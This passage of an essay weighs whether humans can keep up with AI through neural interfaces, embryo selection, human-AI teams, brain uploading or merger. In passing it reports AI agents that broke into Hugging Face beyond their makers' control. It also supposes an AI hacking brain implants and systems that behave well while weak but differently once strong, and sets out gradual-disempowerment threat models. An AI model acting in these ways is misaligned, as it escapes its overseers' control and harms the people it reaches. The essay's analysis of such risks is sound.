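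The hardware would also need to be much better. Members of Neuralink's team told Tim Urban in 2017 that an interface able to change the world would have to record about a million neurons at once. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years, a trend that Musacchio (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take ten doublings, or about seventy years. A well-funded company may beat that trend, and researchers can already image far more neurons in mice through an opened skull. Still, if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will double 21 times in the seven years that the number of recorded neurons takes to double once.

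### Improving thought itself

If thinking is the slow part, the obvious step is to improve it. Scientists have some evidence that they can, but the gains are small, slow to arrive, or limited to people whose memory was already impaired.

Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded the activity that occurred when each patient remembered an image, then stimulated the hippocampus with a version of that patient's pattern. Performance on memory tests rose by about 35%. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) used software to predict when a patient was about to forget a word and stimulated the brain only at those moments, which improved recall by 15% among 25 patients.

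These results are encouraging for people with damaged memories. Epilepsy often harms memory, so stimulation may have brought the patients closer to normal, which would not show that it could improve a healthy person's memory. Remembering lists better is also very different from having better judgement.

Stimulation through the scalp is much safer, but the evidence for it is mixed. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of a single session of weak direct current in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking. Alternating current tuned to the brain's own rhythms looks more effective. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) combined 102 studies of it and found modest to moderate improvements. Schooling still has the best record of any method. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated from data on more than 600,000 people that each additional year of education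 raises IQ by one to five points.

Genetic selection could do more. When parents use IVF, a clinic often has several embryos to choose from, and their genes differ. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the average gain in IQ if parents could choose the embryo with the best genes for intelligence:

| Choice | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
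| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

Choosing from more embryos brings diminishing gains because the best of a set of random draws rises more slowly as the number of draws increases. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the relevant genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points.

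Actual genetic predictions are much less accurate than these estimates assume. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the genetic scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Companies that sell embryo scores now claim larger gains. Few couples produce close to a hundred embryos, so the larger gains in these estimates would require scientists to make eggs from stem cells, which they have done in mice but not for human reproduction.

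Averages understate the effect on research, which depends heavily on exceptional people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a group's average rose by 11.5 points and its spread stayed the same, about one in 78 would, over nine times as many. A country that did this widely could end up with far more first-rate scientists, assuming that IQ measures what makes a first-rate scientist, which is only partly true.

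The delay is harder to get around. A child conceived in 2027 with the best available methods would start doing research around 2050, and her improvement would be fixed while machines went on changing. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection in the laboratory. Scientists would derive eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo, make new embryos from them, and choose again, so that several generations took years rather than a century. They thought five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points. No one has done this in people, and the first such children would still need two decades to grow up.

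### People and AI as a team

On the loosest view of merger, people are already merging with AI by using it, without waiting for surgery or enhanced children. Chess has the longest record of the results of people using AI.

Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help in 1998, a year after Deep Blue beat him. He had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 a month earlier, but when both players used computers they drew 3–3. The machines had cancelled much of his advantage. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won against a field that included grandmasters with powerful machines. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a good process for combining people and machines could matter more than the strength of either.

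For years people cited the success of human-computer chess teams as evidence that humans would always add something. These teams still outscored programs playing alone in a 2014 tournament. Since then, programs have learned to judge positions with neural networks, and a person who overrules one is now usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, top-level games nearly always end in draws. The advantage of human-computer teams over computers alone lasted less than twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

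Chess might be a special case, with fixed rules and a clear winner. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on a much wider range of tasks, each comparing people, AI, and people working with AI on the same task. The teams beat people working alone by a fair margin, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

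The average includes both gains and losses. Teams did better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Teams also did worse on decisions and relatively better on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the results involved creative work.

A person who reviews the work of a more accurate machine can make the results worse. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. A doctor reviews its answers, corrects 3 of the 10 errors, and wrongly overrules 8 of the 90 correct answers, leaving 85 correct. If the AI improves to 99 correct diagnoses, the doctor has one error to catch. If she wrongly overrules even one in fifty of the correct answers, she adds about two errors, so the results get worse even if she catches the AI's one error.

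In some tests in medicine, doctors working with AI have scored no better than the AI alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those using conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers but often did not use them. Better design helped in a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, where doctors used a system that compared its reasoning with theirs. They scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and the doctors' scores with AI was not statistically significant.

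Most of these experiments used AI that is now old, and they measured one-off answers to tasks with a known solution. In real work, people also decide which problem is worth solving, notice that a patient is frightened, and take responsibility for the result, and a skilled person may go on adding a lot in these ways. But the merger argument depends on people adding to the pair's intelligence, and that contribution tends to disappear as the AI pulls ahead.

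People can also learn from better machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over 71 years. The quality of human play had hardly improved for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, with players trying more new moves. This kind of augmentation is valuable because people keep it when the computer is off. The players are still much weaker than the programs they learned from.

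### Augmentation during a halt

Augmentation looks hopeless as a way to keep pace with machines, so its better defenders don't rely on that. They think augmented people could find a safe way to build superintelligence, or could tell a sound plan from a bad one, which is usually easier than devising one. Neither task requires matching a machine's speed, and a few hundred exceptionally able researchers might be enough.

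Yudkowsky has held a version of this view since giving up hope that today's researchers will solve the problem in time. He partly doubts their judgement. He expects the first serious failure with a superintelligence to be the last, so the people in charge must be able to tell without a trial run whether their plan will work. He thinks the people now working on AI are too easily persuaded by their own plans, and that much more intelligent people might recognise when they did not know. Because augmentation would arrive too late to matter without a halt in AI development, he calls for one to give people time to become smarter, probably through biology.

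Yudkowsky's plan to slow AI makes more sense than Musk's, which depends on brain interfaces winning a race that Musk's own AI company is speeding up. Slowing AI development is the obvious thing to try if it is possible and biology cannot be hurried much.

A halt would have to last decades, though, because embryo selection needs about twenty-five years to produce its first researchers, who would then need years to do the research. Meanwhile computing would keep getting cheaper. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured calculations per dollar doubling every two and a half years, and at that rate the same money would buy about a thousand times as much computing after twenty-five years. Governments that began by watching a few enormous data centres would eventually have to watch much smaller ones. They could slow the fall in computing prices by also restricting chip production, but that would make the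 agreement more expensive and give more people a reason to break it.

More intelligent people would also not necessarily be wiser about AI. Some of the most gifted people alive are building it now, and some of them expect it to be dangerous. A generation selected for high IQ might improve safety research and AI research equally, which would be useful during a halt but could be harmful once it ended. Yudkowsky's plan needs these people to work mainly on safety, so whoever ran the programme would have to choose and train its researchers with that in mind.

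Methods that work on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up. In 2023 two writers on LessWrong proposed editing many genes at once in the brains of adults. The edits would have to reach a large share of a person's neurons safely, a problem that Merge Labs also faces with its proteins. The proposal also assumes that genes that influence a developing brain would still have a substantial effect in an adult one. Researchers could spend the first years of a halt testing both the delivery and this assumption.

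## Could uploaded human minds arrive first?

An uploaded person could think faster on a faster computer, and copying her would take only hours. She would not have to wait for a body to heal, learn or grow up.

Some optimists hope that the first minds to become far more capable than humans will be uploaded people. Such minds would start out with human loyalties, so engineers would not first have to solve the problem of what goals to give an AI. The plan protects people only if uploads arrive before superintelligent AI, or soon enough afterward to make a difference.

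### The 2008 roadmap

The standard plan for uploading came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the work into three steps:

- **Scan.** Researchers preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices under a microscope.
- **Interpret.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and estimates how each one behaves.
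- **Simulate.** A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

This kind of scanning destroys the brain. Moravec imagined a patient who stays awake throughout the procedure, but the methods that already work on small samples all require dead tissue.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could reproduce a brain's thinking without understanding how it arises, if they had a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. This partly answers the complexity brake of Allen and Greaves, but it depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Below some level of detail, the brain's workings must stop mattering, just as someone can predict what a computer will calculate without following the currents in its chips. If brains have no such level, they wrote, emulation may be impossible.

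They listed eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected the right level to be between 4 and 6. The roadmap's computing estimates for a human brain vary enormously across that range:

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Calculations per second | When a $1 million computer could manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
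| 4 | Connections between neurons, and when each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4, but that delays it by only 25 years if computing prices follow their 2008 trend. The dates cover only the simulation step.

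### What the fly's wiring can predict

Scientists mapped the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024, they completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. To make the diagram, they stained and sliced the brain and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

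Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a working model the same year. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little they added to it. Every simulated neuron has the same settings, adds up the signals it receives, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits.

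Shiu's team set that constant using one known reflex, in which sugar makes the fly extend its mouthpart. They then predicted what would happen when they activated or silenced other neurons involved in feeding and grooming, and checked the predictions in real flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predictions were correct in 91% of 164 tests. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it supports Sandberg and Bostrom's view that a parts list can be enough to predict much of what a brain does.

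But scientists already understood these two circuits well, so the score is a poor guide to the model's accuracy in the rest of the brain. The model also lacks much of what makes a fly an individual. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it cannot learn because its connections never change. It leaves out most of the chemistry that shifts a brain between states such as hunger and sleep.

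Electron microscope images show how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strongly each synapse acts, how long its signal takes or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Shiu's team could often do without these facts because, as Mineault points out, fly brains are much alike and their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning plays a far larger role in the mammalian cortex. Uploading a particular person would require the details that differ between people, which probably include the synapse strengths that the images do not show.

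Work on the roundworm gives reason for caution. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons quotes sceptics who complain that the worm's wiring has been available since 1986, yet there is still no convincing digital worm. One of the best recent attempts models 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a Silicon Valley start-up, announced that it had copied a biological brain. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed that the copy was making a simulated body move, according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Sukses Ciptakan Replika Otak Digital Pertama di Dunia* (2026). Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human.

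According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, Eon's published brain model is based on Shiu's 2024 work, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. Shiu is Eon's senior scientist and an author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, so that report's favourable account of his model is not independent.

The unreleased part matters because a moving body proves little by itself. Programmers can put a flexible controller between the brain and the body and train it until the body behaves as intended, so the controller, rather than the brain, may be producing the behavior. In September 2026, after the release of a new wiring diagram that includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, found that most did not show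 a full loop from sensing to acting. One hobbyist admitted that his fly had learned a single music track and could not play others. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He was writing about the hobbyists, but the limits he describes in the 2024 model also apply to Eon's brain model.

### From fly to mouse to human

In 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the animal's brain, after recording the activity of roughly 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was alive. The cube contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, but 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly has. By January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the cube's axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

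The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its images took up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes), and that experts had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells at publication.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | about 450 | about 1.2 million |
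| Images at a resolution of 10 nanometres | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Brain volume grows even faster than the number of neurons, because larger brains have longer fibres, and volume determines how much microscopes have to photograph.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning one mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that 20 microscopes could do it in about five years. The Trust estimated that the imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and that checking by people would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's, so scanning one in about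 five years at the same speed per microscope would take 54,000 to 135,000 microscopes.

Those numbers should fall. The cost of mapping one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish, largely because software now does most of the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues think the latest software could make checking about as cheap as imaging. But even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

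Computing is much closer to being ready. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model neuron needs up to 4 million calculations per second and 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole human brain would then need at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second and 2.6 petabytes. The best AI chips they consider hold 288 gigabytes each, so about 9,000 of them would provide enough memory, and a large AI company could afford that many. One team has already run a model the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, but it had no map of the synapses to copy, so the model's wiring did not match any particular person's.

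Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw that brain scanning might lag behind computing. Ordinary customers pay for faster computers, but hardly anyone outside the field needs a machine that scans whole brains in the detail emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Money would help with the scanning, but probably less with learning how neurons behave. In small, transparent animals, researchers can record activity across most of the brain and fit their models to the recordings. In a mouse, light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no likely technology that could record all 70 million neurons at once. So scientists will have to learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. One promising method swells the tissue until synapses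 and labelled proteins are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Researchers have used it to identify about 20 proteins in small samples.

### Which would come first?

Forecasts of brain simulation have a poor record. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in a 2009 lecture to simulate a human brain within ten years. By 2024 his Blue Brain Project had a model of 4.2 million neurons from a rat's cortex, with connections largely estimated by software from the shapes of cells. Sandberg's more careful *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance of human brain emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

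*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts expert forecasts for human brains in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and these mostly concern simulating a brain for a few seconds. The essay finds almost no overlap between these forecasts and those for artificial general intelligence. That is true for people who share Kurzweil's date of 2029, but for anyone who expects such AI around 2050, either could come first.

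Optimists can reply, as they do about brain interfaces, that AI will speed up the science. It has already cut the labour of tracing neurons, and a much better AI might work out how to read a synapse's strength from its appearance. It could also design better microscopes and run far more of them. This makes uploading more likely eventually, but the AI would have to come first. Scanning a human brain, trying the method on mice and collecting recordings from living tissue would each take months, so the same essay expects uploads several years after artificial general intelligence. If governments halted AI development at a safe level, as Yudkowsky wants, researchers could use the time for uploading. Without a halt, people would most need the protection in the years between artificial general intelligence and the first uploads.

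The first uploads might not be fast either. The essay estimates that each would run at up to about five times human speed, using the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips and costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. An hour of the upload's own thinking would then cost at least $4,000 to $16,000. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, that price would take 13 to 18 years to fall to $100. A government might still pay to run uploads of a few outstanding safety researchers, but they could not keep up with AI systems that run many times faster and cost far less.

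Research aimed at uploading could also make the problem worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scientists will learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. They might discover how the cortex learns so much from so little experience. AI developers could use that discovery immediately, without copying the rest of the brain or any person's loyalties. This worry is weaker now that AI has advanced quickly without much help from neuroscience, but AI companies would still value a more efficient way of learning.

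Some researchers welcome the same prospect, and Zanichelli and colleagues note a hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. Whether it would be depends on which parts of the brain scientists understand first. Wiring is the easiest part to map, and the chemistry of mood, attachment and motivation is among the hardest. A mouse's brain contains hundreds of signalling peptides, and researchers can track only a few of them in a living animal. A crude emulation might therefore keep much of a person's skill but lose some of what made her kind, which would defeat the purpose of starting with a human being.

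### Hanson's world of copies

Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, assumes in *The Age of Em* (2016) that engineers learn to emulate brains before they can build AI of similar ability. He then uses ordinary economics to work out what would happen. "Em" is his word for an emulated mind.

A company that finds one excellent engineer can run a thousand copies of her, so the supply of workers grows as fast as factories can make computers. Competition then pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an uploaded mind, or em. Employers want the most productive minds, so most ems are copies of a few hundred people and spend most of their waking hours at work. An em with a short task to do may make a copy of herself that finishes it and then ends. Ordinary humans can't compete for jobs, so those who have investments live off them.

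Ems' lives in this world are hard because minds that can copy themselves cheaply compete with one another, and a kind employer who pays more loses business to one who doesn't. This happens even though nobody has given a machine the wrong goals, and every em began as a person with human feelings. Many of them are probably decent. Selection also changes whose values count, because employers make the most copies of the people most willing to live this way.

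Hanson thinks that most ems would find their lives worth living, as most poor people in history probably did. His forecast assumes that no government or alliance controls copying. Laws could limit the number of copies or guarantee each one a decent income, but a country that passed them would fall behind those that did not, unless all countries agreed to them. The first uploads might be able to impose such rules on everyone, but only if a small group held enormous power. The would-be upload in Yudkowsky's test case wanted that power in order to shut everyone else out.

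Even then, the era of the ems would last perhaps a year or two by Hanson's estimate, before some further change, possibly AI that surpasses them. He expected typical ems to think about a thousand times faster than people, so they would experience this as a thousand years or more. They could use that time to work out how to make such an AI safe, but they would be working for the lowest possible pay in an economy that rewarded whoever finished first.

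## Would merging end the conflict between humans and machines?

Suppose surgeons could link a brain to a computer as closely as anyone likes, or replace it with one, before machines had pulled far ahead of people. To make their case for merger, Musk and Altman would still have to show that merged people and machines would have nothing left to fight about.

### Four places for people

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers asked what place people could have in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. He found four options:

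- **Extinction.**
- **Isolation.** People and machines live apart, perhaps with one side in a virtual world, and have little or no contact.
- **Inferiority.** People share a world with the machines as lesser beings.
- **Integration.** People become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers thought isolation from the machines would resemble a country closing itself off from progress elsewhere. Living alongside them as inferiors might not work, because the machines would think enormously faster, and it threatened to make human lives much less significant. He thought this second option would look better if the machines cared about human happiness above everything else, but he still preferred to be their peer.

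In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) accepted that people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. He considered gradual uploading, which replaces the brain neuron by neuron, the safest way to do it.

Chalmers presented this as an argument from self-interest. He thought people could reasonably disagree about whether it is morally better to enhance human beings or create a better species. The four options can also exist side by side, with some people integrated while others live as inferiors or die. Conflict could then arise over who gets which option.

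### Would the merged person survive?

Susan Schneider doubts that merging with machines would benefit the person who chooses it. According to the Library of Congress (2025), her book *Artificial You* opens with a scene set in 2045 at a "Center for Mind Design", a shop that sells upgrades such as genius-level mathematics and access to the thoughts of loved ones. She asks how many upgrades a customer could buy and still be the same person.

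In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt published in Nautilus in 2019, Schneider mainly argues against Moravec and Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. Her example, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, resembles Kurzweil's puzzle of the two Rays. A dying man pays a company to copy his mind into an android, then climbs out of the scanner as himself, still dying. Kurzweil left his puzzle open, but Schneider concludes that having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person, since the man and the android can't both be the original. She suggests that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time, which the android does not.

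In reply, Chalmers turns Moravec's intuition about small steps into a good argument that people can survive merging gradually. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. If no single operation kills him, Dave still exists after 100 months, with no biological brain left. He has also followed an unbroken path, so he meets Schneider's extra condition.

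Chalmers similarly argues that Dave would stay conscious. Otherwise, his consciousness would either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, one tiny part would make the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, Dave might stop experiencing colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, because the new parts make him behave exactly as before. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible.

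This has not settled the matter among philosophers. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees, so each operation kills Dave slightly. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, 54% of the philosophers who answered held or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% favoured survival. The question did not specify a gradual replacement, which might have attracted more support for survival.

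A bigger problem is that Chalmers's argument covers only parts that do exactly what the old ones did. Dave ends up with the same abilities and character he had before, perhaps running faster. To become superintelligent he has to change, and Schneider warns about too many changes. Schneider and Turner (2020) argue in *Could You Merge with AI?* that radical enhancement might fail the people who choose it even if it is medically safe and no company or dictator misuses it.

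People do survive large changes. A woman of fifty has few of the memories, beliefs or abilities she had at four, and nobody thinks the child died. But she has also dropped most of the child's aims. Dave might likewise survive enhancement but end up wanting things he would once have hated, and whether the conflict ends depends on what he wants.

### Whose goals steer a hybrid?

Kurzweil expects the artificial part of people's intelligence to become the larger part. It is then unclear whether the person is still in charge.

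He sees no problem here, because he thinks people already are what they build. "We created that," he said of machines that use language, in remarks Fortune published in November 2026, adding that it did not come from Mars. He believes that expanding how we think is what defines humans. He has a point about older inventions. Literate people think with the help of an alphabet that others devised, and they don't worry that it controls them.

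But an alphabet, unlike an AI agent, has no goals. Humans also built the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but their makers did not control them.

Kurzweil could argue more convincingly that a small part can steer a large one. The hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger, thirst and sex, weighs about four grams in a brain of about 1,400, yet it strongly influences the rest of the brain. A few grams of human tissue might steer a vast artificial mind in the same way. In the brain, though, the cortex learns what to pursue partly from signals that deeper regions send it. Engineers would have to design the artificial part to take its aims from the person in a similar way, and to keep doing so after it had far outgrown her, so merging would still leave them with the alignment problem.

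A person who merged with a machine might not notice if it changed what they liked. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues in Amsterdam described a 59-year-old man whose doctors had treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder with an implant that stimulated a brain region involved in reward. Months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash and bought all his CDs and DVDs. When the implant stopped, he went back to his old favourites. This was a harmless change in one patient, but it suggests that an implant can alter what someone likes without the new taste feeling foreign to them.

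People who grew up merged would be even less likely to notice. Altman wrote in a footnote to *The Merge* that he could still remember having an attention span, but his friends' young children did not know it was something to miss.

One safeguard is to let the person switch the artificial part off and decide whether she approves of what it has been doing. This works while she can still understand what it did. Once most of her judgement comes from the artificial part, she may misunderstand the question with it switched off, but with it on she would be relying on it to assess its own actions.

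### Competition among merged people

Even if every artificial part kept serving its user's interests, merged people would still compete with one another. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition might gradually remove what people value about being human.

Bostrom considered uploaded minds that can copy and edit themselves. One danger is that they replace more and more of their own mental parts with better ones bought from specialists, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but no one is conscious. Another is that they stay conscious but stop enjoying life. Humour, music, play and conversation take time and energy, and Bostrom suggested that people evolved some of these habits because they advertised health and intelligence to mates and allies. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort would gain nothing from those habits, and any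 that kept them would lose ground to minds that only worked.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, thinks technology will free people from the constraints that once made their human traits useful, and that those who shed the traits may outcompete those who keep them. Sotala compares this to a 1960s experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. The strands that copied fastest took over. They no longer had to infect bacteria, so they could lose the genes for it, and after 74 transfers they had lost 83% of their length.

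*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on uploads. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need human work. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, the paper argues, firms and states can manage without people, and those that insist on keeping people in charge will lose to their competitors.

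People as a whole could lose their influence even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. Aligning individual systems, which Altman now puts first, would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

Sharing out the wealth doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kulveit and Douglas point out that states funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them. If governments paid everyone from the profits of AI, people would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. Moravec cited the Gulf oil states as evidence that people could live happily on wealth that others produced, but those states are also evidence that such people may have little say in government.

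Merging may end the conflict only temporarily, because an economy of merged workers would need people only as long as their human part added something. In chess, that period lasted less than twenty years. A merged person who kept handing over whatever her artificial part did better would end up as one of Bostrom's outsourcers.

These arguments can make the process sound more certain than it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Progress might well stall if customers lost their incomes and governments lost public support. Competition also removes traits only when losing is fatal. Someone who owns a house can spend her days painting badly and still survive among more capable rivals, because the law protects her property.

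The law could protect merged people in the same way. But such laws, like limits on copying uploaded minds, would work only if every country followed them. Bostrom therefore thought the world might need a singleton, his term for a single highest level of decision-making that no rival can overturn. A dictator would be one example, but *What is a Singleton?* also describes gentler forms, such as advanced cultures that come to share the same basic values, or a moral code whose followers favour other followers. People could adopt such a code whether or not they had merged.

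### People outside the link and companies inside it

Some people will refuse to merge. Kurzweil has sometimes promised that machines will look after them, but The Nation quotes him as saying that people who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

Others will be unable to pay to merge. Kurzweil's usual answer is that a new technology is expensive when it works badly and cheap by the time it works well, as mobile phones were. That is less likely to be true of surgery, which needs skilled people and a hospital, so his answer depends heavily on his nanobots. And if merger protects people from machines, those who have to wait ten years for the price to fall are unprotected until then. Merger would then leave two unequal groups of humans as well as the machines, which is what Hibbard feared when he asked which of us AI would be.

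People who merge with machines will depend on whoever makes the device. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. The implant restored her confidence, and she came to regard it as part of herself. NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money in 2013. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep the implant, but doctors removed it against her wishes. More recently, over 350 people with artificial retinas made by Second Sight learned that the company had stopped supporting the devices.

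A company that reads brain signals could also learn things its customers never meant to share, as the Stanford speech decoder did when it picked up numbers that volunteers were counting silently. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) for a right to "cognitive liberty", which would include mental privacy and freedom of thought. People without implants need this right too. Farahany describes employers who already use brain-wave headsets to check whether workers are tired. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection, examined the policies of 30 companies that sell brain-sensing devices to consumers and found that 29 had access to customers' brain data with no meaningful limits.

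Governments can regulate how companies use brain devices. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. These laws mainly concern what data companies may collect and keep. It is harder to decide what a company's device may write to the brain, and a customer whose wishes the device had altered might never complain.

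Security is a more familiar problem. In 2017 American regulators announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because a hacker within radio range could have changed the patient's heartbeat or drained the battery. They knew of no patient who had been harmed. A device that handled much of a person's thinking would be a far more valuable target than a pacemaker, and much harder to check because its job would be less simple. The attacker might also be an AI, in which case the merger would have given machines access to people's minds.

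### Altman's "one team"

Altman wanted one team whose members all care about everyone's well-being. Merging would put everyone on one team, but it would not make them care about one another.

Humans already belong to a single species, and they still fight each other. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946, and most of them took place within one country. The sides in a civil war often share a language and a religion as well as a species. Altman says that conflict arises when two sides want something that only one can have, which explains these wars too. Merging people with machines does not make land, energy or power less scarce.

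A more literal merger might do better at ending conflict. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* describes science fiction in which technology pushes people to combine into fewer minds, with pooled consciousness and shared bodies. A single mind would have nobody to fight, though several such minds could still go to war. A single mind would also have no separate members to care about one another, as Altman said he wanted.

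The more serious difficulty is that the AI has to be safe before anyone merges with it. If a superintelligence has good goals, it will not harm a person whether or not she connects her brain to it, so merging isn't needed for peace. If its goals are bad, connecting gives it direct access to her brain. If she can't tell which, she takes the same risk that merging was supposed to remove.

In Chalmers's paper, too, merging can depend on the machines' values. He says people might integrate with superintelligent machines after others have built them, perhaps because the designers made the machines value human enhancement. He advises developing human-based intelligence first if possible, and otherwise giving the machines values that are friendly to humans.

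Altman could reply in two ways. First, people could begin to merge while AI is still too weak to do much damage, and learn to manage it as it improves. This is sensible, and roughly how people learn to use any dangerous tool. But it fails if a system that behaves well while weak behaves differently once it is strong, and nobody yet knows how often that would happen. Second, a close link would let the person see an AI's mistakes sooner. But that helps only while she understands them and can still overrule the machine, and she loses both abilities as the artificial part takes over her thinking.

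### A merger that would escape the problem

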